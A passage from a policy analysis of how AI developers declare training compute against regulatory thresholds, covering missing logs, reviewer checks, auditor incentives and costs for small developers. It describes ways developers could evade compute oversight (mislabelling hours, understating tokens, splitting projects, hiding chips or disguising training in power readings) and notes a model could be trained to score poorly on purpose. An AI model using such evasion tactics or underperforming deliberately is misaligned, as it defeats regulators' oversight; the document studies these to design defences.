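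The declarant should assign every chip-hour to exactly one phase. A calculated total covers only the training that the developer describes, so failed runs and tests could otherwise be left out when a phase moves from the default to the calculated method. Their hours should stay in the declaration at the default rate unless the counting rule excludes them and the declarant can show what ran.

Mixing methods is safe with a default of 100%. With a lower default, developers could choose whichever method gives the lowest figure for each phase, repeating the selective reporting described earlier within a single project.

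### Missing logs

Rules for missing data have to discourage gaps as well as fill them. EPA worried that lenient substitute values would encourage operators to switch off their monitors when emissions were high, and cement makers, for example, might be able to predict when that would happen. It therefore requires values higher than at least 90% of a unit's past readings for shorter gaps and 95% for longer ones, and in some cases the maximum. Cement makers argued that this was unfair because emissions from their kilns vary so much. EPA rejected the lower values they proposed but let them group past readings by operating condition, which makes the rule less harsh. It also noted that power companies had raised the share of time their monitors worked from around 95% to over 99%.

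A developer can probably predict when its chips will be busiest. Utilisation is probably highest during steady pre-training and lowest while engineers debug, so a developer that wanted a low average could lose the pre-training logs and keep the debugging logs.

The EU uses a slightly different formula for continuous monitors. If an hour's reading of a gas concentration is missing, the operator substitutes the average plus two standard deviations. The mid-sized company's utilisation averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so this formula would give 52% for the missing hours.

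If a tenth of the company's logs were missing, the EU formula would give a total of about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, including the 5% margin on the measured part, which is still below the threshold. If the missing hours were instead counted at 100% utilisation, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. Under that stricter rule, the company would stay below the threshold only if no more than about 5% of its logs were missing.

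A compromise would be to use the EU formula for gaps of up to 1% of the hours and 100% for anything more. Small failures are inevitable in a cluster of thousands of chips, and a developer could hide very little in 1% of the hours.

Before using any formula, a declarant should look for other evidence. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) ranks the options for emissions, from recovering the data at the original quality down to expert judgement. For compute, the order might be:

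- **A second copy of the readings**, for example from the cloud provider. If it is as accurate as the lost log, it needs no extra margin.
- **A less accurate source**, with the loss of accuracy added. If the rules allow 2% uncertainty and the substitute has 6%, the declarant adds 4%.
- **An estimate from a related quantity**, such as power, plus two standard deviations of its past error.
- **The default method** for the hours that remain.

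The guidance dates from an earlier version of the EU rules, but the current version still requires conservative substitutes for missing data. The guidance interprets "conservative" as an estimate at least as high as the true figure 95% of the time. It advises against using one safety margin for all cases, because 2% may be too much for a steady quantity and too little for one that varies with the seasons.

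The most important missing record for the calculated method would usually be the token count. Saved copies of the model often record how many training steps it had completed, which may be enough to reconstruct the count. If not, the declarant can use the default for that phase.

Some developers may submit nothing. When the operator of an installation in the EU fails to report its emissions, the authority makes its own conservative estimate. An AI authority could estimate training compute in the same way, using hardware-hours from the cloud provider. For a developer with its own cluster, it could multiply the total number of chips by the length of the whole period. The resulting high estimate would give developers a strong incentive to declare on time.

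### Changing the method between declarations

An EU operator needs approval to change tiers or to move between calculation and continuous measurement. If it is unsure whether a change needs approval, it uses the old and new methods in parallel and keeps both sets of results until the authority responds.

Compute rules could allow some changes of method more freely. A developer that measured its last project should be free to use a default of 100% for the next, as this can only raise the declared figure. Reviewers should pay more attention to a move from measured to calculated totals, which would lower the mid-sized company's total from 8.8 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP before margins, although the number of operations is the same. If developers had to report both figures the first time they made such a change, the reviewer could see how much of any fall comes from the method.

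The decision is harder when a developer continues to train a model it has already declared. Suppose the original default total was 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and a year later the developer adds 500,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning, bringing the cumulative total to 1.08 × 10^25. If the developer can show that the original training took only 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, then adding a 30% margin to that figure gives a new total of about 5.9 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

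There is no good reason to forbid this correction, but it requires records that the developer did not need at the time. EU operators must keep their records for at least ten years, and US operators of small power units must keep theirs for three. A developer should probably keep its records for as long as anyone continues to train the model, including token counts for projects far below the threshold.

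### Reporting duties and prohibitions

The US option is the better model for a reporting duty. The developer can choose its own method, start work without permission and correct the classification later. If it misses the deadline for supplying a better figure, it takes on the duties until it supplies one. A wrongly classified developer loses some time and money, but its project can continue.

A prohibition needs more control in advance, as in the EU system. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, an operator must have its monitoring plan approved before the monitoring period starts. If it surrenders too few allowances, it pays a penalty of €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered. Such a fine works for emissions because each excess tonne does about the same harm, but it would do little about a prohibited model that already exists.

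Under a prohibition, a developer whose projected default total is below the limit could start training if it had a fixed budget of hardware-hours, preferably one enforced by an independent cloud provider. A developer with a higher projection would need an approved plan that names the method for each phase, and would have to keep a running total with missing hours counted at 100%. It would have to stop before the running total, including its margin, reached the limit.

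If keeping logs would be unreasonably expensive, a developer could use the calculated or default method, but the prohibition should still apply and the authority should not accept a less conservative figure. This rule would be strict at low limits. At the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, the default total reaches the limit after 281,000 H100-hours, or 130 chips running for 90 days. A developer with 35% utilisation and only a bill as evidence would have to stop after about a third of the operations that the treaty allows.

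## Checking a declaration for errors and gaming

A reviewer has the declared total, the entries behind it and whatever records the rules require. Most wrong totals will probably come from honest mistakes, such as a misread invoice, so it makes sense to start with quick checks and ask for sensitive records only if those checks turn up a discrepancy.

Erben and colleagues distinguish between under-reporting, where a developer reports too little compute for a model, and never reporting the model. The checks in the table deal mainly with under-reporting.

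| Check | What a discrepancy looks like | Innocent explanations | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The hours of all listed jobs do not add up to the site's capacity | Repairs, idle chips, other customers | Scheduler records for the unmatched hours, confirmation from each cloud provider |
| Peak throughput | The declared peak differs from the official figure for that chip | Wrong column of the data sheet, wrong chip version | Serial numbers, training configuration |
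| Arithmetic | The entries give a different total | Rounding, averages over mixed chips | The declarant's own calculation |
| Agreement between methods | The calculated total is above the default total, or far below it | Failed runs, reinforcement learning, slow chips | Token counts, a list of jobs for each phase |
| Power | The site used much more energy than the declared hours explain | Cooling, other equipment, other tenants | Meter readings for single rooms or racks |
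| Cost | The developer paid for many more hours than it declared | Customer service, experiments, unused reservations | Invoices for each project |
| Abilities | The model performs like others that took far more compute | Better data or methods, distillation | Training records, a list of teacher models and purchased data |

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The hardware check starts from the site instead of the project. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal version, in which a developer shows that none of its workloads contributed to a run above the threshold and that the workloads together add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

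Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a formula for a reviewer who knows the declared operations but not the hours they took:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

Reviewers would assume a high utilisation, because a low one could overstate the hours needed for the declared work and so hide undeclared work. But this can make an honest developer with low utilisation appear to be hiding compute. Suppose a developer spent 10 million H100-hours on a declared run of 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, at 25% utilisation. A reviewer who assumes 50% can account for only 5 million of those hours, and the other 5 million appear to have been used for something undeclared.

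Baker and colleagues suggest assuming only the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping developers reach it. Matching hours against scheduler records avoids this assumption, so it is the better first step when the reviewer has reason to trust those records.

When a developer rents from several cloud providers, no single provider can check the developer's total compute, because each sees only the part it supplies. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers verify who their large customers are, add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. This works across providers only if they report to a common register.

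### Ratios that point to a cause

Many mistakes change a total by a recognisable factor. Before writing to the declarant, the reviewer can divide the larger of two conflicting figures by the smaller:

- **About 1.3** may mean that the declarant used the peak of a PCIe card for an SXM chip (1.31), or that a measured total includes recomputed operations (1.33).
- **2** suggests a confusion between dense and sparse peaks, or a 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run.
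- **8** suggests server-hours in place of chip-hours.
- **3,600** means that someone forgot to convert hours into seconds.
- **The ratio of total to active parameters**, which is 18 for DeepSeek-V3, suggests that someone counted every expert in a mixture-of-experts model.

A matching ratio is only a lead, and the reviewer still needs the document that confirms it. Under a treaty, even a chip's official peak performance may need checking. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip maker could collude with a developer from the same country, and they suggest comparing the maker's chips with known ones.

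### Comparing the calculated and default totals

Dividing the calculated total by a default total that assumes 100% utilisation gives the declaration's implied utilisation. A result above 100% is impossible if both totals cover the same work. A result between 60% and 100% is higher than developers usually achieve, and the most likely causes are missing hours, a peak figure that is too low or an exaggerated token count. A result below 20% usually means that the chips spent much of their time waiting or did work that the calculation leaves out.

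Erben and colleagues consider a factor of two between hardware-based and parameter-based estimates normal, and treat a factor of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance. Their hardware-based estimates use real utilisation, so this limit is too strict for estimates that assume a default utilisation of 100%. The published figures for Llama 3.2 1B exceed it, and those of a project dominated by reinforcement learning could too. A gap that large is a good reason to ask for a list of jobs, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

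Agreement between the two figures is also weak evidence of honesty, because both come from the developer. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing them will not expose a developer who falsifies both consistently.

A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how a data centre that both sides trust could re-run part of a declared workload to confirm that it took place. The reviewer might choose a few stretches of training between saved copies of the model and compare the results. Re-running a thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP run takes 10^22 FLOP, which 64 H100s at 35% utilisation would finish in about five days. However, the developer has to let the trusted site use its data and code. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool such tests as an unsolved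 problem. Re-running cannot show that the developer did no other training.

### Power, cost and abilities

Energy use gives a rough check on declared hardware-hours, and EU providers already have to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip including its share of other equipment, so 2.4 million hardware-hours should take around 2.4 GWh. A meter reading twice that high would justify further questions, but hot weather alone could explain one 20% higher.

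Power measurements can also help to check declared workload labels. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular cycle of large training runs, which alternate about once a second between heavy arithmetic and communication. In simulated five-minute recordings of a data centre that had declared only inference, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The false-alarm rate was 1%, which would mean about three false alarms a day under continuous monitoring.

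They then tested eight ways of hiding the cycle. The most successful avoided detection in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, this kind of hiding also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but the data centre was simulated, and other work with a similar cycle also sets off the alarm.

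Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, checked declared workloads by measuring the current that flows into the chips. A model fitted to permitted work detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Neither method shows whether hours labelled as inference belong in the total. The European Commission counts inference used to generate synthetic data, but not inference used to answer customers. To tell the two apart, the reviewer needs records of customers' requests.

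Cost is an even rougher guide to compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. At $2 per H100-hour, the same compute costs $5.6 million at full utilisation and $16 million at 35%. Invoices are still useful because companies already keep them for accounting, and an unexplained $20 million of chip rental is hard to overlook.

Testing the model's performance is the only check that needs no records from the developer. A language model's error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly as training compute rises, and this error predicts benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from these scores, for example in spot checks of models declared well below the threshold.

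An estimate of training compute based on a model's benchmark scores would have wide error bars. Better methods let newer models reach the same score with less compute, and a distilled model such as DistilBERT could badly mislead a reviewer because it learned from a larger model. If a score is unexpectedly good, the reviewer should therefore ask about teacher models and purchased data before suspecting that the declared chip-hours are too low. A developer can also train a model to score poorly on purpose, which would make the estimate too low.

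### How each method can be gamed

| Method | Main weakness | Why a false figure might look normal | Counter-rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Missing hours, wrong labels, wrong number format, projects split into parts | The total is correct for the hours entered | Account for all hours at the site, count hours without evidence, assume the smallest format, add up linked projects |
| Calculated | False claims about design, tokens or the list of phases | A low total looks like low utilisation | Inspect the model and its saved copies, re-run samples |
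| Measured | Altered or missing logs, a lenient auditor | The logs are detailed and agree with each other | Copies held by the cloud provider, supervised calibration, auditors chosen by the authority |

If the default utilisation is 100%, a developer gains nothing by hiding its actual utilisation, so it is more likely to manipulate the other inputs. Labelling hours as "customer service", for example, can lower the declared total more than any plausible argument about utilisation. The best protection is the rule suggested earlier, which counts hours unless the developer can show that the work was exempt.

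Splitting is harder to police. Suppose three firms train the same model in turn, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. All three stay below 10^25 if each declares only its own work, but the last firm has to declare 1.2 × 10^25 if the count includes all earlier training of the model. Casper and colleagues count legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, and suggest that rules might apply to developers or families of similar models instead of single models. Their definition leaves out informal cooperation, so it seems safer to count all the compute used to train a model's weights, whichever firm used it. This also covers a developer that splits one project into stages and gives each a new name.

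A false figure is probably most likely to go unnoticed under the calculated method. The mid-sized company in the earlier example had a default total of 2.45 × 10^25 FLOP and a calculated total of 8.4 × 10^24. If it reported half of its real token count, the calculated total would fall to 4.2 × 10^24 and the implied utilisation would fall from 34% to 17%, close to the 18% that the Beam model's developers reported for a real run. Without independent evidence of the token count, the reviewer would have no reason to suspect the figure.

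The reliability of the measured method depends on who controls the records. Kimpson's experiments show that missing evidence can be much safer than false evidence. When the recording of permitted work left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, which made the omission obvious. When the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could accept later training as normal and raise no alarm. An authority should therefore supervise any calibration and keep its own copy of the recording.

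### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

A two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, provides the best evidence from emissions rules of how reports go wrong when the audited company pays the auditor. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent an independent agency to take the same readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit.

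Under the system's rules, an auditor could lose its licence over inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants typically paid auditors less than a proper set of measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly chose half of them for a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant its auditor at random.
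- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
- The independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

False reports of compliance became 80% less likely. The same auditors reported more truthfully at these plants than at the others, so the arrangement mattered more than who the auditors were. The plants also polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

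China's carbon market shows what can happen when a high default is combined with weak auditing. Companies that could not calculate their own parameters had to use a conservative value, which could overstate emissions by 20% or more, according to Jiemian's *China's carbon market needs better data*. This gave companies a reason to obtain their own measurements, some of which were false. In late 2021, the environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams. China Daily (2022) reports that they found falsified test reports and fake samples, and that one consultancy had advised companies that had kept no coal samples to supply fake ones. Another firm, hired to verify reports, mainly walked around the site and took pictures, according to ministry findings reported by S&P Global.

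A default of 100% utilisation can overstate compute by 200%, so developers would be much more tempted to falsify a calculated or measured total. The arrangement in Gujarat would suit the measured method well, except that an inspector can return to a factory two weeks later but not to a finished training run. For the repeat checks, inspectors would instead have to use raw logs that the developer could not edit, or re-run part of the training.

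Bunching just below the limit is also harder to interpret for compute than for a plant's readings. Plant readings vary partly by chance, so a cluster at 95% of the standard is suspicious. But a developer can plan a training run to stay at 95% of a threshold, and rules that offer a fixed budget of hardware-hours may encourage this. Reviewers should select such declarations for closer checks more often, without treating them as suspect.

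### A declaration that does not add up

A hypothetical developer owns a site with 4,096 H100s and trains a model there over 90 days. It declares 2.40 million hardware-hours, which gives a default total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below a threshold of 10^25. Its technical documentation describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

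The calculated total is below the default total, as it should be, but it implies a utilisation of 74%. The reviewer asks how the developer used the rest of the site.

| Use of the site | H100-hours (million) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared project | 2.40 | The developer's statement |
| Serving customers | 4.80 | The developer's statement |
| Another declared project | 1.10 | Audited logs |
| Idle or under repair | 0.30 | Repair records and power readings |
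| Unknown | 0.25 | None |
| **Capacity** | **8.85** | |

Three mistakes could each explain the high utilisation. If the developer trained in 8-bit but calculated utilisation from the 16-bit peak, the true utilisation was 37%. If the documentation gives a planned token count and the developer stopped training halfway, the true utilisation was also 37%. Or the declaration may leave out some hours. At 35% utilisation, the run would have needed about 5.1 million hours.

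The training configuration, which is easy to check, shows that the run used 16-bit numbers. The saved copies of the model record enough steps for 15 trillion tokens. The remaining figure to check is the number of hours. Records of customers' requests account for only 2.2 million of the 4.8 million hours labelled as customer service, and the scheduler shows that the training program ran during the other 2.6 million. The project therefore used 5.0 million hours, at a normal utilisation of 35%.

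Until the question is resolved, the accepted figure should be the default total, counting every hour that might belong to the project at the highest peak performance not yet ruled out.

| Stage of the review | Hours that may belong to the project | Peak | Figure that stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds the discrepancy | 7.45 million | 8-bit | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Configuration shows 16-bit training | 7.45 million | 16-bit | 2.7 × 10^25 |
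| Request records confirm 2.2 million hours of customer service | 5.25 million | 16-bit | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Reviewer accepts a calculated total for the 5.0 million hours | 0.25 million at the default | 16-bit | 9.1 × 10^24 |

The final figure is the calculated total with a 30% margin plus the default total for the unknown hours. The reviewer does not change the figure for the audited project, much as reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol replaced only the faulty component.

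The developer ends up below the threshold, but until then it has the duties of a developer above it. Under a prohibition, it would also have to stop training the model. It would have reached the same result much sooner if it had declared all 5.0 million hours and submitted a calculated total.

The evidence doesn't show whether the developer meant to mislead. Its engineers may have moved the run to chips reserved for customers, and the scheduler may have kept the old label. The reviewer could ask who launched the jobs and when, and whether the same label hid training in earlier projects. One mislabelled group of jobs calls for a correction, while repeated mislabelling would justify requiring audited logs.

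### Hardware that nobody declares

A developer that trains a model on secret chips declares no hours for it, and default factors cannot correct the omission because they only multiply the hours declared. This is a serious objection to relying on declarations alone, since the scheme would then burden only the developers that cooperate.

The usual reply is that finding hardware is a separate task with its own tools. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known facilities, tracking new chips and finding existing chips that nobody monitors. Declarations help only with known facilities. Tracking new chips looks feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the fast memory they need. A registry could track each chip from the factory to its data centre, and the reviewer could check a declarant's inventory against that record.

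Existing chips are the weak point. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, but around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

The table combines their assessment of how visible a facility is with the time it would need to reach different thresholds at 35% utilisation.

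| Hidden H100s | Visibility if nobody conceals the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Satellites can find it | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | Satellites can mostly find it, by its cooling equipment | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | Its cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or supermarket's | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
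| 100 | Fits into a 12-metre container | 11 months | 9 years | 92 years |

The reply is therefore fairly convincing for a threshold of 10^26, where a secret project would need a very large site or a long time. It is weak for the 10^24 prohibition proposed by Scher and colleagues, because a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could reach that limit in about a month. Active concealment weakens the reply further, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

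A registry of sites also needs a suitable minimum size for the clusters it covers. The revoked US executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s at peak. That minimum would be far too high for checking a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a cluster a tenth of that size reaches the threshold in about a month.

Domestic rules have an advantage here over treaties. When a company releases a model, everyone knows it was trained somewhere, and the authority can ask where. Treaties also have to deal with secret military models, whose existence no public release reveals.

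People who work on a project may be the best remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, who could check the parts of a declaration that cover their own work. The EU's whistleblower protections already cover breaches of the AI Act. It is unclear how well this would work against a state that chose loyal staff and told each of them little. Facilities too small for satellites to be useful also need fewer people, so tip-offs about them would be rarer.

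## Burden and fairness for smaller developers

The burden of a tiered scheme on small developers depends mostly on the threshold. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 adds 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP to the default total every hour. Dividing a threshold by this figure gives the number of H100-hours a project can use before reaching it, and multiplying those hours by a rental price gives their cost. The table uses two hourly prices from autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the October rate for completed rentals, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November median of $3.92 for advertised on-demand rates.

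| Threshold | H100-hours until the default total reaches it | Rental cost | Example with a similar default total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,800 | $7,700–11,000 | Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, on four H100s for 31 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 281,000 | $770,000–1.1 million | Llama 3.2 1B |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | $7.7–11 million | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | $77–110 million | Llama 3.1 405B |

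*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the source of the Pythia-2.8B training time, also surveyed 50 academic researchers about their hardware. Most could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or weeks at best. Eight A100s running for four weeks have a default total of 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP, so a typical academic project stays below every threshold discussed here. The survey is small and dates from April 2024, but 10^24 FLOP is more than 100 times the four-week total.

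Shared national clusters are an exception. Khandelwal and colleagues report that Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. A project using all of them would reach a default total of 10^24 in 28 hours and 10^25 in 12 days. The US Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, exceeded its reporting thresholds for models (10^26) and clusters.

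The lowest threshold is the one that would affect small groups. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP and at clusters of 16 H100s, which is two ordinary servers. If the default assumes full utilisation, sixteen H100s reach a declared total of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but at 35% utilisation they need three weeks to perform that many operations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement also becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors can cross it.

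### Unequal overstatement

A default utilisation of 100% overstates a team's compute by a factor of one divided by its true utilisation. The default total is 6.7 times the real compute for a team at 15% utilisation, but only 2.5 times for a team at 40%.

If two teams each use a million H100-hours, both declare 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although the team at 15% utilization performed 5.3 × 10^23 operations and the team at 40% performed 1.4 × 10^24. The default treats them equally if the aim is to regulate spending on hardware, but not if the aim is to regulate capable models, which is the usual reason for a compute threshold.

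This would be especially unfair if small teams generally had lower utilisation, and some evidence suggests they do. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained Pythia models with ordinary, untuned settings, training took about six times as long as the chips' peak throughput implied, so utilisation was about 17%. Pedersen and colleagues also note that teams running smaller experiments do not usually invest in tuning.

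University clusters also have low average GPU utilisation. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored 319 A100s at a university for ten days in 2024 and found an average utilisation of 29%. Half of the jobs averaged below 5%. *DeepShare* (2026) reports 19.8% for a university cluster with 219 older GPUs. On the Polaris supercomputer, about three quarters of jobs used their GPUs for at most half of their runtime, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025).

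However, these cluster figures are weak evidence about training. Chemists and chemical engineers used about 61% of the GPU time in the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, and computer scientists only 5%. The averages can also include hours when nobody had reserved the chips, and a declarant with scheduler records would not count those hours. But the measure in that study counts a processor as active while it waits for memory, so utilisation relative to peak throughput was probably lower than 29%.

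There is also good evidence that size is not the main cause. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best combination of free software techniques made training 4.3 times as fast on average. Together with the sixfold figure, this implies a utilisation of about 70% on one to eight GPUs, which is higher than most large developers achieve. That is probably too high for a real run, because the researchers extrapolated from a few training steps on random data. But the result suggests that the small teams' problem is a lack of tuning rather than chips.

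*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that larger models need more parallelism, which makes large clusters less efficient. Exchanging data between chips adds about 10–15% overhead at 64 GPUs, and splitting a model into four successive stages adds 15–25% idle time. A team with a single server largely avoids both the overhead and the idle time.

The Beam model is the clearest case of a large project with low utilisation. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, its developer, Reflection, pre-trained it on 6,144 Nvidia B300 GPUs over 21.9 days. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the default total is

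6,144 × 21.9 × 24 × 3,600 × 2,250 × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The default overstates this run's compute almost eightfold, a larger overstatement than for the team at 15%. Part of the gap comes from interruptions, as only 77% of the time went into steps that Reflection kept. In later training on texts of 512,000 tokens, utilisation was 7.7%.

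Reflection also used about 10,500 GB300 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning. If all of them were assigned throughout and had the same peak throughput, this adds 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP to Beam's default total, bringing it to 8.3 × 10^25. A developer like this is far from small, but it would depend on a better method much more than a typical university group would.

Older chips do not seem to be at a disadvantage either. With tuned settings, training Pythia-1B on four chips takes 77 days with RTX 3090s (gaming cards from 2020), 18 days with A100s and 8 days with H100s. The default totals are 1.9, 1.9 and 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, respectively. The H100s have the highest total because the small model uses less of their capacity.

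Groups without a scheduler may be the worst off. A group that owns one server with eight A100s and keeps no records would have to count every hour of the year as use, which comes to 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes academic use as intense during training and close to zero between experiments, and puts expected average use below 30% for machines that each belong to one researcher. Such a group should install a scheduler, which is free, but must do so before the project starts.

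A declarant with scheduler records must still use each job's actual runtime rather than its requested duration. Sheinberg and colleagues found that the requested duration was within a factor of two of the actual runtime for only about 20% of jobs. A declaration based on requested hours could therefore be several times too high even before the default factor is applied.

### When the overstatement matters

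The main reply to the fairness objection is that the default is optional. It needs less data than any other method, and an overstated total has no consequences if it is still below the threshold.

This reply is right for most small developers, but the default harms inefficient ones over a wider range of training compute. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a team at 15% utilisation has a default total above the threshold once it has performed 1.5 × 10^24 operations, while a team at 40% reaches that point at 4 × 10^24. If projects were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about twice as many would fall between that point and the threshold at 15% as at 40%.

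A team in this range can usually use the calculated method, because anyone who trains a language model knows its size and ordinary training software records the number of tokens. Beam's pre-training, for example, comes to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% margin, well below 10^25.

The calculated method is less useful for trial and error. Under the rules suggested earlier, failed runs and tests count towards the total at the default rate unless the declarant can show that they are exempt. Suppose a team at 15% utilisation faces a prohibition at 10^24 FLOP and spends 300,000 H100-hours on experiments and another 300,000 on its final run. At the default rate, the experiments alone count as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, so the project is over the limit whatever the team can show about the final run. The experiments and final run together actually used about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the limit.

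An inexperienced team probably spends a larger share of its hours on experiments than a company that has trained many models. The fairness objection is therefore serious for a prohibition at a low threshold. The rules could weaken the objection by accepting a software count for each experiment, even if the developer kept no other logs.

### What each method costs

Nobody appears to have published the cost of declaring training compute by any of these methods. The closest official estimate is for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 under an executive order that was later revoked. The Federal Register lists a burden of 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined, which would be about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies. The estimate covers much more than compute, including security measures and safety test results.

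The table uses those 333 hours for the measured method, though that figure is probably high. The other amounts are assumptions: 8 hours of staff time for the default method, 60 for the calculated method, and 150 hours for an outside auditor. Staff cost $100 an hour and the auditor $200. The last three columns compare the cost with what a project whose default total just reaches the threshold would pay to rent H100s at $2.74 an hour.

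| Method | Cost of the declaration | Share of the bill at 10^22 | Share at 10^24 | Share at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $800 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Calculated | $6,000 | 78% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Measured | $63,000 | Eight times the bill | 8% | 0.8% |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the pattern would hold. At 10^25 FLOP, even an audit costs less than 1% of what the chips cost. At 10^22 FLOP, an audit would cost several times as much as the research, and a week and a half of paperwork could take up most of a small budget. The EU emissions rules set a €1,000 limit for installations with low emissions. By that standard, a small developer should have to submit little more than a default total.

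Carbon border reporting shows where small developers are likely to spend staff time. SCS Global Services' *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification* (2026) calls the monitoring plan the biggest practical barrier. A factory must write a plan that meets 22 requirements before anyone can verify its data. During the site visit, the verifier typically speaks to top management, a quality manager and several specialists. In a team of five, one person would have to fill all these roles. The verifier also spends more time on data kept in spreadsheets, so firms with simpler systems may face longer audits. SCS sells verification and readiness assessments, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty of preparing, but the 22 requirements come from EU rules.

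Reporting frequency also affects the burden on developers. The proposed US rule would have required quarterly notifications, and a company that crossed the threshold once would have had to file seven more quarterly statements even if it had nothing to report. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, asked for reports once or twice a year, and for 60 days rather than 30 to answer follow-up questions. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the burden on open-source projects could be disproportionate because they do not fit traditional models of ownership. A project with dozens of volunteers may have no one who knows the total hardware-hours. One declaration per model, from whoever releases it, would be simpler than quarterly filings, though a prohibition would still need a check before training.

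### Certified hours and free counting tools

Cloud providers could help most easily, since they already hold the records that Heim and colleagues would use for compute accounting. Each invoice could list the exact chip version, the chip-hours and the compute total calculated from default factors. This would prevent mistakes such as reading server-hours as chip-hours, and leave the developer with almost nothing to do. If the provider also recorded chip activity, the developer could replace the default total with a measured one.

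However, this would not reach most academics. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing and relied mainly on their institution's own machines. A university's computing centre could issue the same certificate. The centre belongs to the same institution as the developer, but one that serves a dozen departments has little reason to falsify figures for one of them.

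Subletting creates another gap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some renters had begun to sublet parts of their clusters. The provider's records would then assign a small developer's hours to the company it sublets from. Each renter would have to pass certificates down the chain and account for the hours it sublets.

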